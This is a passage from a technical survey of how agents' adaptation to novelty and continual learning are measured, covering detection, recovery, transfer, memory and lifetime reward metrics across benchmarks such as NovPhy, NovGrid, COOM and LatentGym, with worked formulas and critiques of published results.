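The agent's detection rate had little relation to its win rate. It detected hard class changes in almost half the trials but won only 28.9% of the games, barely more than the 25% expected with four equal players. It missed two-thirds of the hard representation changes, yet won more often than before. It probably didn't need to detect them, because it read much of the board's current state directly from the simulator.

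The 94.4% after medium attribute changes means some changes made the game easier for this agent. The grades are also an unreliable guide to difficulty, since the agent won more games after hard representation changes than after medium ones. *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (Nikonova, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more principled scale, which grades a change by how hard it makes the task the agent already knew.

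The programme's reaction score has a weakness of its own. As Gopalakrishnan and colleagues define it, the score is

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{\text{agent's win rate after the change}}{\text{baseline agent's win rate before the change}}$$

Any strong Monopoly player scores well on this measure, whether or not it adapts, and this agent led its best rival by 13 points before anything changed. Kejriwal and Thomas also record the percentage change in the agent's own win rate, which removes that advantage. After hard class changes, the agent lost 62% of its win rate. The best rival's figures imply a 32% loss, if the same team was the best rival in both rows.

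### Noticing the change

Gamage and colleagues use the programme's two standard measures of detection. For a set of trials T, the share of correctly detected trials is

$$\text{CDT} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[FP_t = 0 \ \text{and}\ TP_t > 0\big]$$

where $FP_t$ counts the alarms before the change in trial t and $TP_t$ counts those after it. The detection delay is the average number of changed tasks up to and including the first alarm, over the correctly detected trials.

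An agent can get a perfect CDT without looking at the game by always raising an alarm on the last task of a trial. Its detection delay would reveal this, as would a set of control runs, in which all its alarms would be false. The same detector can also get a much lower CDT when the change comes later, because it has more games in which to raise a false alarm. A detector that raises a false alarm in 2% of games has an 83% chance of raising none in nine unchanged games, but only a 36% chance of raising none in 50.

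In NovPhy, one agent fires birds at random and has a detector that monitors its pass rate for shifts. When round blocks became magnetic, this agent was credited with detecting the change in 55% of trials, more than any of three hand-programmed agents that aimed their shots (18% to 46%). Its average delay was 18 tasks out of a possible 40, about what one would expect from alarms at random moments. People detected the same change in 95% of trials, nearly always on the first or second task.

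Gamage and colleagues also identify a conflict between testing detection and testing adaptation. They designed every change so that the old solution stops working, because an agent that can carry on as before has no reason to adapt. But this makes detection trivial, since the agent only has to monitor whether it has started failing. Testing detection properly requires separate trials in which the old solution still works after the change. They left these trials out of NovPhy because they were mainly interested in adaptation.

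An agent may be slow to detect a change because the change is hard to notice, so *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) proposes measuring that difficulty for each change. For example, if a die is loaded to show a six a quarter of the time, even a perfect observer needs about 80 rolls before the expected surplus of sixes reaches two standard errors. An agent that detects the loaded die in 90 rolls is therefore doing well, but it should notice an added third die much sooner.

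*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) makes a similar allowance by counting the delay from the first step at which the change is observable. It measures false positives separately, in the unchanged training environment. In the change-detection task of *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), the agent first explores an environment, then enters a version with one altered rule and must report the change as soon as it finds it. The agent is penalized for reporting too early and must also identify the exact frame in which the change occurred.

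People can adapt to a change without noticing it. Gamage and colleagues tested 40 combinations of change and scenario with 47 volunteers. The hardest to detect was a stronger upward air current in levels that need only a direct hit. Players only had to adjust their aim slightly, and those who reported no change did about as well as those who reported one.

Language-model agents often have the opposite problem. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested seven models on tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. Their software examines a successful solution, finds an assumption behind it, such as that a certain folder accepts new files, and alters the computer so that the assumption is false. The alteration is there from the start of the task, so this is not injection in the strict sense, but it contradicts what the model has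 learned to expect. Each altered task has an unaltered twin and a third version whose instructions disclose the alteration. With P for the success rate in each version,

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{P_{\text{disclosed}} - P_{\text{novel}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}}$$

The first quantity is the loss, and the second is the share of the loss that disclosure recovers.

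On the easiest of three task sets, GPT-5.4-mini outscored Kimi-2.6 on the ordinary tasks, 94.5% to 92.7%, but scored lower on the altered ones, 61.9% to 74.7%. Telling the models about the alterations recovered 72% of the loss on average. A step-by-step reading of their attempts suggests that the loss came partly from failing to adapt after noticing a change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was different in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% of attempts, compared with 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Weaker models more often retried the approach that had just failed.

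GPT-5.5 has an advantage in this comparison because it generated the altered tasks, and Singh and colleagues kept only those it could solve at least once. Even so, the gap after recognition is too large to dismiss. *AdaExploreBench* (2026), which changes hidden rules without notice during the interaction, also found that language-model agents were weak at exploring and adapting.

A tester can separate noticing a change from adapting to it by running each trial twice, telling the agent about the change in only one of the runs. NovPhy includes both conditions but does not test the same agents in both. All seven of its learning agents were told when the change came, and the hand-programmed ones were not, so part of any difference between the two groups may come from being told.

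### Measuring loss and recovery

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a tool that changes a grid world of doors, keys and lava at a chosen episode. It sorts changes by their effect on the length of the best solution. A barrier makes the solution longer, for example by requiring two keys for a door that used to need one. A shortcut makes it shorter, and a "delta" change, such as a door that now needs a different key, leaves the length the same.

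Let E′ be the changed environment, $P_0$ the performance of the agent before it has adapted at all, $P_1$ its performance after one episode there, and $P_\infty$ its performance once it stops improving. Three of NovGrid's four metrics are then

$$\text{resilience} = P_0(E') - P_{\text{random}}(E')$$
$$\text{asymptotic adaptive performance} = P_\infty(E') - P_{\text{random}}(E')$$
$$\text{one-shot adaptive performance} = P_1(E')$$

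The fourth, adaptive efficiency, is the number of steps until performance settles. Subtracting the random agent's result matters because a change can make a task easier for every agent. If lava stops being deadly, for example, even the random agent reaches the goal more often.

Balloch and colleagues trained an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 500,000 steps and then changed which of two keys opened the door. Resilience was 0.05, performance after one episode was 0.22, and the agent settled at about 0.8 after roughly 300,000 more steps. A random agent scored zero. The jump from 0.05 to 0.22 in a single episode is surprisingly large and may be partly noise, which is a risk for any metric based on one episode.

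Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, divide the test into four phases: training, injection, adaptation and a final evaluation. Two of their five metrics are the success rates at the end of training, $S_{\text{pre}}$, and after adaptation, $S_{\text{post}}$. A third is the time to adapt, $T_{\text{adapt}}$, which runs until the agent meets a preset standard. The other two are

$$I_{\text{novelty}} = S_{\text{pre}} - S_{\text{immediate}}, \qquad \Delta t = t_{\text{pre}} - t_{\text{post}}$$

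Here $S_{\text{immediate}}$ is the success rate just after the change, and t is the average time the agent needs to finish the task. By this formula, a positive Δt means the agent has become faster. The paper's results table marks lower values as better, so it must subtract in the opposite order.

The task is to craft a pogo stick from materials scattered around a grid. In one test, fences appeared around the trees. The success rate of a hybrid agent, which plans with explicit rules and starts learning only when an action fails, initially fell by 41 percentage points, and the agent needed about 66,000 steps to adapt. The success rate of an agent that continued its reinforcement learning fell from 100% to zero, and it needed about 702,000 steps. Their final success rates were similar, at 95% and 92%, but the hybrid agent's solutions were 169 steps longer than before, compared with 91 for the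 other agent. Both agents had to break a fence, which made some extra steps unavoidable, but the hybrid agent had also learned a less efficient solution.

Goel and colleagues' results table shows that when the crafting table caught fire, the hybrid agent needed about 252,000 steps to adapt, while the ordinary learner needed about 127,000. This contradicts their conclusion that hybrid agents adapted faster in every case.

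Success rates don't show whether an agent has found a shortcut. In another test, a chest appeared that held every ingredient for the pogo stick. The hybrid agent's plan still worked, so it never started learning and had no reason to open the chest. The ordinary learners still succeeded almost every time and saved about three steps. A tester who looked only at the drop and recovery in success rate would have concluded that there was nothing to adapt to.

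The metrics can disagree even when all of them are sound. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time, falls to 30% after a change and climbs back to 80% over 300 episodes. Agent B succeeds 60% of the time, falls to 35% and is back at 60% after 100 episodes. If both recover in a straight line and then stay level, the results are:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 60 points | 25 points |
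| Episodes to recover | 300 | 100 |
| Share of the loss recovered | 83% | 100% |
| Final success rate | 80% | 60% |
| Successes in the first 200 episodes after the change | 93 | 108 |
| Successes in the first 1,000 episodes after the change | 725 | 588 |

B drops less and recovers faster and more completely, but A ends up considerably better. Comparing total successes doesn't settle which agent is better, because A's total overtakes B's at about episode 312, so the result depends on how long the tester chooses to continue after the change.

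The definition of recovery matters just as much. If it means regaining 95% of the old success rate, only B recovers, after 88 episodes. If it means reaching 70% success, only A recovers, after 240 episodes. It is safest to fix the definitions in advance and report each agent's whole curve alongside its control runs.

Gamage and colleagues average the pass rate over all the tasks after the change and, separately, over the last part of them. On the second measure, one learning agent beat people at the levels with magnetic blocks, 75% to 69%, but the agent's average covers the last 20 of 40 changed tasks, while the average for people covers only the last two of four. When the slingshot was on the right, people passed 97% of their last tasks and no agent passed any. The adaptive agents aimed with a supplied trajectory planner that assumed the normal setting and that they could not adjust, so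 they could hardly have passed, and their recovery score here measured a limit of the harness.

### When the agent sets off the change

In all these tests the tester decides when the change comes, but in *AbideGym* (Aryan, Liu and Childress, 2025) the agent's behaviour triggers it. The environment is a small grid in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. If the agent stays on one square for too long, the key stops working and a coloured tile appears that opens the door instead. If it still doesn't move, the grid grows, for example from four by four squares to six by six, and the agent goes back to the start.

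AbideGym introduces changes within an episode, so the agent has to abandon a plan it is carrying out. A change is triggered when the agent stays still for too long, which makes agents hard to compare. A competent agent that never hesitates never encounters the change, so it gets no score for adaptation. An agent that paces between two squares is as stuck as one that stands still, but it also avoids the change because each move restarts the timer. A fairer trigger would be a point that every competent agent reaches, such as picking up the key.

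*General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) describes the General AI Challenge of 2017, a contest run by the Prague company GoodAI in which agents moved to the next task only after succeeding at the current one. At each step, the agent received one byte of data and a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and sent one byte back. To solve an instance of a task, it had to collect a set number of positive rewards without a negative one in between. After enough quick solutions in a row, the next task began without any signal to the agent. A slow solution reset the count of quick solutions to zero. The agent that finished the whole curriculum in the fewest steps within 24 hours won.

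Entrants could train on a public curriculum, but the evaluation used a different, hidden one. The public tasks were simple enough that a programmer could hard-code the answers into an agent, but that agent should fail on tasks its programmer has never seen.

SAIL-ON introduces a change on schedule, even if the agent has been playing badly. In the General AI Challenge, every agent must meet the same standard before it gets the next task, but agents meet it after very different amounts of experience. An agent that cannot master the third task never reaches the fourth, so the contest gives no evidence of how it would have performed on that task.

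The standard itself can decide the winner. If an agent solves each instance with probability p, the average number of instances it needs for N successes in a row is

$$\frac{1 - p^N}{p^N\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose one agent solves 90% of instances from the start and never improves, while another fails the first 15 and then solves all the rest. If the requirement is five in a row, the first needs about 7 instances and the second needs 20. For ten in a row, they need about 19 and 25. For 20 in a row, they need about 72 and 35, so the second agent meets the requirement first. Agents that have learned very little can also meet a low requirement, since one that succeeds half the time gets five in a row after 62 instances on average.

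### Order and spacing

A run with several changes takes less time than several runs with one change each, but the results are harder to interpret. Suppose a tester swaps left and right in the grid and later swaps up and down, and the agent recovers faster from the second swap. The second swap may be easier, or the agent may have learned from the first to check its controls. The tester can distinguish these explanations by running the swaps in both orders. SAIL-ON's Monopoly trials avoid the problem by allowing only one change each, and NovPhy also returns the agent to its original state before every trial.

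Sometimes the tester wants to measure the carry-over. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges, Evaluation and Opportunities for Open-World Learning*, argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning it gets better at handling disruptions as it meets more of them, much as an immune system does. A loss that shrinks from one change to the next would be evidence of this, provided it is averaged over many orders of the changes so that the later ones are no easier than the earlier ones.

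In the General AI Challenge, small tasks come first because they teach skills that the larger ones need. Feyereisl and colleagues doubt that an agent could solve the larger tasks in reasonable time without these skills. If the large tasks came first, the same agent might never get past the opening task.

The spacing between changes determines how much of each recovery the tester sees. If a second change comes 150 episodes after the first, agent A from the example above has climbed back only to 55%, while B has been at 60% for 50 episodes. A would look weaker, although it would have reached 80% with another 150 episodes. If changes come at regular intervals, such as every 200 episodes, an agent may learn the schedule and start exploring when the next change is due. Drawing the gaps at random prevents this, but the shortest gap still has to be long enough for the slowest agent to level off.

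## Measuring learning across a sequence of tasks

When an agent works through several tasks in a row, what it learns on one may improve its performance on the next, worsen it, or have no effect. Rising scores aren't enough to show that earlier learning helped, because the later tasks may be easier. To measure the effect of the earlier tasks, the tester has to score the agent on tasks it isn't currently working on and compare it with an agent that lacks its experience.

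### A table of scores after each stage

Suppose an agent learns tasks A, B and C in that order. Before training and after each stage, the tester freezes the agent and measures its success rate on all three tasks.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| After learning A | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| After learning B | 60% | 85% | 25% |
| After learning C | 70% | 50% | 90% |

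Let $R_{i,j}$ be the success rate on task j after stage i, with stage 0 meaning before training, and let K be the number of tasks. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on later ones. One common version takes the score on each task just before the agent trains on it and subtracts the untrained agent's score:

$$\text{FT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\big(R_{j-1,j} - R_{0,j}\big)$$

Here that is 30 − 10 for task B and 25 − 5 for task C, so forward transfer is 20 points. Backward transfer is the effect of later tasks on earlier ones:

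$$\text{BT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\big(R_{K,j} - R_{j,j}\big)$$

Task A ends 10 points below its level just after training and task B ends 35 below, so backward transfer is −22.5 points. Forgetting is the same quantity with the sign reversed. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) also treats negative backward transfer as forgetting. *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks* (2020) instead defines backward transfer as a change in loss, so a positive value means performance got worse. The sign convention is worth checking before comparing two papers.

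The averages also omit how the agent's score on A changed during training. Learning B lowered it by 20 points, and learning C then raised it by 10. Only the full table shows both changes, so it is worth publishing alongside the summary.

### Forgetting nothing and learning slowly

Forward transfer can also mean that the agent learns a new task faster, even if it starts no better. *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) measures it this way, using task sequences built on the video game Doom. In the eight-task sequence with changing goals, the agent has to hide from enemies in one task and hunt them in another. It trains for 200,000 steps on each task, and every 1,000 steps the researchers test it on all the tasks. They scale each score so that a random player gets 0 and an agent fully trained on that task gets 1.

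If $\text{AUC}_j$ is the average success while the agent trains on task j, and $\text{AUC}_j^{\text{scratch}}$ is the same average for an agent that starts from nothing, then forward transfer on that task is

$$\text{FT}_j = \frac{\text{AUC}_j - \text{AUC}_j^{\text{scratch}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_j^{\text{scratch}}}$$

An agent that averages 0.6 where the fresh learner averages 0.5 has a forward transfer of 0.2, because it gained 0.1 out of a possible 0.5. The table gives averages over ten random seeds for five of the methods on the eight-task sequence.

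| Method | What it does about old tasks | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Nothing; it just keeps training | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| L2 | Penalises every change to the weights | −0.04 | −0.32 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to the weights that mattered most | 0.05 | −0.38 |
| PackNet | Freezes the most important weights after each task | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| ClonEx-SAC | Keeps samples of old behaviour and imitates them | 0.00 | 0.27 |

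L2 would be the best method here if forgetting were the only measure, but it retained old tasks by making the network so rigid that it learned new ones more slowly than a learner starting from scratch. Plain fine-tuning learned new tasks almost as well as PackNet but lost about half of what it had learned before.

These results apply to a single task order, and the agents always knew which task they were on. Tomilin and colleagues say that performance depends heavily on what the network learns from the first task, but they lacked the computing power to shuffle the order.

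Anyone copying the method should also be careful with the formula for average performance, because the published figures must come from a different calculation. As printed, the formula averages over the whole run, including the time before the agent has met a task. With eight tasks that the agent can't do before meeting them, the result could be at most about 0.56, but the results table lists 0.89 for ClonEx-SAC.

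### Five metrics for lifelong learning

DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which began in 2018, had to assess five teams working in five different simulators, from household robots to StarCraft II. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New et al., 2023) describes the metrics the programme used. Each run alternates between blocks of learning and blocks of testing, during which learning is frozen.

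| Metric | What it compares | Counts as lifelong learning if |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later test scores on a task, minus the score just after learning it | above 0 |
| Forward transfer | Score on a task not yet learned, after learning another task, divided by the score before | above 1 |
| Backward transfer | Score on a task already learned, after learning another task, divided by the score before | above 1 |
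| Relative performance | Total score while learning a task, divided by that of an agent that learns only this task | above 1 |
| Sample efficiency | The best level reached and how soon, relative to the same single-task agent | above 1 |

An agent that reaches the single-task agent's best level with half the experience has a sample efficiency of 2.

One image-classification system had a forward transfer of 1.00 in every run, which indicates no transfer, and an average sample efficiency of 3.40. The system was designed to adapt quickly once it saw data from a new task, but this version of forward transfer is measured before the system sees any of that data. A measure based on the learning curve, like COOM's, is better suited to capturing fast adaptation.

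The metrics also showed trade-offs. A team working in a driving simulator suspected that strong protection against forgetting was locking in poor early solutions, and cut its strength to a tenth. Where tasks recurred in shuffled order, performance maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26 and relative performance rose by about 30%, but sample efficiency fell by about half. Weaker protection was, surprisingly, associated with less forgetting, though the evidence for the change in performance maintenance was borderline (p = 0.055). Across the programme, 13 of 18 system configurations met the threshold for forward transfer, and only 3 met the threshold for performance maintenance.

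Ratios caused problems when scores were low. A rise from 1 to 3 gives a ratio of 3, while a rise from 60 to 80 gives only 1.33, and the ratio is undefined when the starting score is zero. Baker, New and colleagues offer an alternative, (a − b)/(a + b), which is defined even when one of the two scores is zero. They also tried to measure whether agents recovered from setbacks faster as they gained experience, but abandoned the attempt because some agents never recovered and the results for the others were too noisy.

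Their protocol recommends at least 11 runs, with the tasks in different orders. It also distinguishes sequences that present each task in one long block from sequences that split each task's experience into three shorter blocks. Both designs need boundaries between tasks, which some environments don't have.

### What experience contributed

For language-model agents with fixed weights, the most important control is to run the same agent on the same tasks with its memory cleared before each one. Asawa and colleagues use this control in their gain measure.

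Suppose an agent with memory solves 40% of the first 50 tasks in a sequence and 60% of the last 50. With its memory cleared before every task, it solves 40% and 55%. The contribution of experience is

$$(60 - 40) - (55 - 40) = 5 \text{ points}$$

The other 15 points would have appeared anyway, most likely because the later tasks were easier. The remaining 5 points may be due to chance, because each figure comes from only 50 tasks. If the results are independent, the difference between 60% and 55% has a standard error of about 10 points. Each condition would need about 780 late tasks for 5 points to equal two standard errors, though comparing the two agents task by task usually reduces that number.

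Asawa and colleagues also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar r^{\,\text{stateful}} - \bar r^{\,\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\,\text{stateless}}}$$

For the late tasks in the example, that is 5/45, or 11%. The best system in the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, had a gain of 25.4%. The same model with a notepad had a gain of 18.2%, but its normalised reward was only 3.5%, compared with 22.3% with the full history. A system that starts out weak can therefore improve substantially and still perform poorly.

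Averaging over many shuffled task orders evens out difficulty across positions in the sequence, as it does for injected changes, so the agent without memory should have a flat performance curve. Shuffling also prevents one lucky order from deciding the result. Shuffling is unsuitable when the order is part of the test, such as when a database changes its format halfway through.

The two agents also need equal compute. An agent with memory may use extra model calls to write and reread notes, and the agent without memory could have used those calls for another attempt. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a persistent agent's lead can depend on the time limit. It tested five agents on sequences of machine-learning problems, normally with 30 minutes for each problem, and compared persistent versions with versions that started afresh every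 time. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, the persistent versions led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline they led by an average of 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

Experience mainly helped the agents reach a first working solution sooner (9.2 minutes sooner for Kimi K3), and the fresh agents then caught up. An owner who can wait the full half hour would therefore gain little from experience, but it would help one who needs a quick answer.

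Clearing the memory doesn't show whether its content mattered. In another experiment, on one stream of forecasting problems, Qin and colleagues gave agents summary cards from earlier related problems, cards from an unrelated stream, or no cards. Related and unrelated cards improved the final results by similar amounts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Some of the benefit may therefore come from general working habits, or from having notes at all, rather than from lessons about the problem.

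Memory can also harm performance. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested a code-repair agent on 27 pairs of task streams in random order. Storing lessons separately for each family of tasks scored 0.063 higher than using one shared memory and 0.055 higher than never updating the memory. The shared memory was therefore, if anything, slightly worse than a memory that was never updated.

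How useful a memory system appears also depends on the baseline. In *SCLATE* (2026), every memory configuration beat having no memory, across ten models, but add-on memory systems scored below the harness's built-in memory in 11 of 50 cases. Comparing the add-ons only with an agent without memory would not have revealed those 11 cases.

### Finding out why an agent improves

If an agent with memory does no better than one without, the tasks may have had nothing useful in common, or the agent may have missed the pattern, or noticed it and ignored it. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani et al., 2026) separates these explanations by building every sequence around a hidden variable that the tester knows. In one game, the agent guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. Halving the range each time takes up to ten guesses. But the target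 in every game of the sequence is 592, 781 or 926, and an agent that has noticed this needs at most two guesses.

The seven environments include Wordle, Hangman and a task of choosing the best candidate from a series. The tester can vary how much the instructions reveal about the pattern and how much feedback the agent gets after each task. If $r_i$ is the reward on task i of N, the basic scores are the total reward, the final reward $r_N$, and the improvement $r_N - r_1$.

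Mittal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now superseded, and found three kinds of failure. Without a hint, the models often treated each game as new and started again by halving the full range. With a hint, they sometimes found the pattern but didn't use it. Gemini identified that the previous nine numbers had all fallen between 1,461 and 2,278, then guessed 5,365, the middle of the full range. When the instructions described the pattern outright, the models sometimes relied on it so heavily that they did worse than with less information.

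To separate gathering information from using it, the researchers let one agent play the first m tasks and then hand its complete history to another. Let $R_{\text{tail}}(A \to B)$ be the reward on the remaining tasks when A plays first and B takes over. With a reference agent C in the other role, the advantages of B over A are

$$\text{exploring: } R_{\text{tail}}(B \to C) - R_{\text{tail}}(A \to C)$$
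$$\text{exploiting: } R_{\text{tail}}(C \to B) - R_{\text{tail}}(C \to A)$$

They used this to compare two versions of Qwen3-8B, one trained on single games and one trained on sequences of ten related games. In number guessing, the total reward over ten games was 2.23 before training, 3.36 after single-game training and 5.78 after sequence training. Swapping in the sequence-trained agent as explorer raised the later reward by 0.7% to 17.4%, depending on the switch point and the reference agent. Swapping it in as exploiter raised the reward by 13% to 30%. Sequence training had therefore mostly taught the agent to use what it knew. This is plausible for number guessing, because solving a game reveals the number however the agent searched. The balance between exploring and exploiting differed in other environments.

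The improvement score can be misleading even in such a controlled setting. On a Hangman pattern absent from training, the untrained model improved by 88% from first task to last and the sequence-trained model by only 30%. But the untrained model started much lower and still scored lower on the last task, at 0.60 against 0.70.

### From basic tasks to advanced ones

An agent can remember the number 592 without learning anything it can use elsewhere. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent shows continual learning only if its gains survive delay and interference and extend beyond the episodes it remembers, and if it can revise them when the world changes.

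*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the last of these with simulated housework. It has 168 basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, and 100 advanced tasks, such as tidying a room, that combine parts of several basic ones. At each step the agent sees a picture and picks an action from a list. An advanced task takes at least 12 steps, and the agent may use three more.

Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra were each tested in four harnesses. The eight combinations completed 3% to 12% of the advanced tasks without experience, and 16% to 52% after practising two related basic tasks. Neither a full record of the practice nor a written summary was consistently the better form of memory. GPT-5.6 Terra completed 52% of the advanced tasks with the full record and 26% with the summary in the Codex harness, but 16% and 34% respectively in Hermes.

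In a separate test with two harnesses, practising a single basic task raised success from 8–10% to 28–40%, but practising up to six brought no consistent further gain. Huang and colleagues conclude that current agents can't extract enough new information from additional examples. But the agents may also have been learning how the test works. After practice, they chose far fewer actions that were impossible in the current situation, and one example may be enough to teach them to avoid such actions. The main experiment has no condition in which agents practise unrelated basic tasks, which would separate knowledge of the interface from skills the advanced task needs. Without it, the jump from about 10% to above 30% is good evidence that practice helps, but weaker evidence that agents recombine skills.

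### Optimising the same agent twice

Experience can also change an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools or control code around its model. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested three methods that automatically rewrite the harness while the model, GPT-5.5, stays fixed. The tasks were hard command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each method first had 200 practice runs on 12 tasks. The researchers then tested the resulting agents on those 12 tasks plus 10 new ones, gave each method another 200 runs on all 22, and tested again. They ran each task twice per test.

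The published transfer rate covers all 22 tasks, so it mixes old and new tasks. The column for the 10 new tasks alone can be calculated from the other published rates.

| Agent | First phase (12 tasks) | Transfer (all 22) | New tasks alone (10) | Final (all 22) | Average of the three published rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 62.5% | 56.8% | 50% | 56.8% | 58.7% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 35% | 72.7% | 66.0% |
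| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 70% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 65% | 77.3% | 76.4% |

GEPA's agent improved on the tasks it practised but did worse than the original agent on new ones. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, and many of the added lines were lessons about particular tasks. Meta Harness made general repairs, such as better detection of when a command has finished. These carried over well to new tasks, but its second round made the agent worse. RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do, and it was the only method that both transferred well and kept improving. Wang and colleagues suggest that this rule prevents forgetting and also filters out changes that help only on particular tasks.

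The case for RELAI-VCL is weaker than the averages suggest. The researchers work for the company that makes it, and the samples are small. RELAI-VCL's final lead over GEPA is two successes in 44 attempts, and on the new tasks alone it had one fewer success in 20 attempts than Meta Harness. The average also favours the original tasks, because the first 12 count in all three rates. Only about 15% of its weight falls on new tasks that the optimiser had not yet practised. GEPA's failure on those tasks is the more useful result, because its first-phase score did not predict it.

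The final rate doesn't measure forgetting either, because a gain on the other 10 tasks could offset a loss on the first 12. A tester who wanted to know whether the first round of optimisation had helped the second would report the two groups separately. They would also apply each method to a fresh copy of the original agent, with the same 200 runs on all 22 tasks but no first phase.

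## Scoring one continuous lifetime

The tests in the previous section either pause learning to score the agent or compare it with a copy that starts afresh. A deployed agent gets no such pauses. A program that controls a building's heating, for example, can't repeat its first winter, and nobody tells it when the tenants change. The strictest form of online evaluation reproduces these conditions by giving the agent a single lifetime in which the tester never resets the world, announces a change of task, or holds a separate test phase.

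*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that every deployed agent is in this position if it behaves suboptimally and still receives a reward signal. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) explain that dividing a run's log into episodes does not by itself disqualify the run. An episode boundary matters only if the agent or its learning process depends on it as a signal, or if a reset restores an earlier state and erases the consequences of the agent's actions.

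An early example is Jelly Bean World, a 2020 simulator that generates an endless grid of coloured items as the agent explores. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, used a version in which the agent sees the 11-by-11 block of squares around it. Some items always give a reward of 0.1. Others give −1 or +2, and their values swap every 150,000 steps. The world never restarts, and the agent has to discover each swap from its rewards.

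### Reward totals and what they hide

The simplest score for a lifetime of T steps is the cumulative reward:

$$G_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Total lifetime reward counts every early mistake, but it doesn't show when the agent earned its reward. Suppose agent A averages 0.3 per step for the first 750,000 steps in Jelly Bean World and 0.1 for the next 750,000, while agent B does the reverse. Both finish with 300,000, although A is getting worse and B is improving. Rare disasters are also hard to see in a long total. An accident that loses 10,000 points lowers the average over ten million steps by only 0.001.

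To see the trend, testers average the reward over the last w steps:

$$\bar r_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} r_i$$

Mesbahi and colleagues average over a window of 1,000 steps in Jelly Bean World. If an agent needs 20,000 steps to relearn after a swap, that window shows both the drop and the recovery. A window of 300,000 steps would always cover one complete cycle of swaps, so its curve could stay flat while the agent failed repeatedly. The latest value of a windowed average also leaves out everything before the window, so an agent that wasted its first million steps can look ideal at the end.

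A low reward may mean that the agent is bad or that the world offers little. Regret, which the bsuite experiments measured against perfect play, allows for this:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

where $r_t^{*}$ is what perfect play, or some other comparator, would have earned at step t. This works when the tester knows the best possible result. In Jelly Bean World nobody knows the best route through an endless grid. The comparator would also have walked elsewhere and collected different items, so after a few steps it would no longer be in the agent's situation. A large regret may therefore come from one early turn, even if the agent has behaved sensibly ever since.

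### The argument against expected return

Researchers usually want to know an agent's expected return, the average it would earn over many repetitions. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that this is the wrong main measure for an agent that never stops learning. The paper treats its use as one of four habits that support one another. Researchers model the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, and usually assume that the agent can get back to any state. They aim for a finished product, such as an optimal policy. They score that product by its expected return and test it in environments that reset.

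Their argument assumes that learning should continue. If the agent could find a fixed optimal policy, it could then stop learning. Continual learning is therefore for worlds that change unpredictably, or seem to because they are far more complex than the agent. Such worlds don't reset, and the agent cannot reliably return to an earlier state. This makes it impossible to estimate the expected return from a given starting point, because that would require repeated samples from the same point.

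Average reward per step needs no episodes, but it depends on where the agent ends up, as the longer version of *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) points out. If some regions offer more reward than others and the agent cannot move freely between them, a high average may reflect luck.

The argument is stronger for a deployed agent than for one in a simulator, where a tester can start a hundred fresh lifetimes and average their rewards. That average is a valid estimate of how much reward a new agent will earn, but it is weaker evidence of how well the agent adapts, because it also depends on the quality of the places the agent happens to reach.

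### Deviation regret

Bowling and Elelimy propose judging an agent by how well it acts in the situations it actually reaches. At each step, the evaluator asks how much more the agent could expect to earn from there if it changed its behaviour in some systematic way. The average of these differences over the lifetime is the deviation regret. In the notation of Elelimy and colleagues, slightly simplified, it is

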